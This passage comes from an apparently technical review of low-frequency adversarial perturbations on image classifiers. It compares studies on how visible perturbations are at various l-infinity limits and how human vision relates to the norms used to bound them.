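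### Are the successful perturbations small?

An ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 0.063. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 0.063 has about twice the root-mean-square change that Guo and colleagues allowed (√0.001 ≈ 0.032), and so about four times the mean squared error.

In the examples from Sharma and colleagues, perturbations restricted to the lowest 128 frequencies per axis, or fewer, are visible at this limit, while unrestricted ones are hard to see even at 32/255. The smooth perturbations still don't change a person's answer, because a photograph of a standing woman still looks like a standing woman.

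The difference comes from human vision, which is much less sensitive to very fine patterns than to moderately coarse ones. At a normal distance from a computer screen, a wave that repeats every 17 pixels is close to the scale people see best, while one that repeats every 2 pixels is far from it. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't account for this, and neither does the ℓ2 norm, which gives every DCT frequency the same weight. Kouni and colleagues argue that limits based on Gabor patches match human perception better, but they tested this with an automatic image-similarity score, not with human observers.

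Maiya and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger images. This is consistent with the visible examples, because their usual limit on ImageNet was 4/255, which gives a quarter of the amplitude and a sixteenth of the mean squared error of those examples. They too judged visibility from example images. On a plain background, a smooth change of 4 brightness levels might be noticeable.

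Undefended networks are vulnerable to low-frequency changes too small for people to see. *GSBA$^K$* fooled a ResNet-50 on most images with an average change of under one brightness level. The attacks on the 2017 defences used limits of 16/255 and 32/255, so they can't show whether adversarially trained networks are equally vulnerable to such small changes. The gains that Maiya and colleagues measured at 4/255 suggest that networks with multi-step adversarial training are less vulnerable.

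Sharma and colleagues also suggest that a network that relied on low frequencies could resist imperceptible perturbations without adversarial training. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on low-frequency CIFAR-10 images, and their result casts doubt on this suggestion. However, they attacked the network with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and smooth changes of that size may be visible on such small images.
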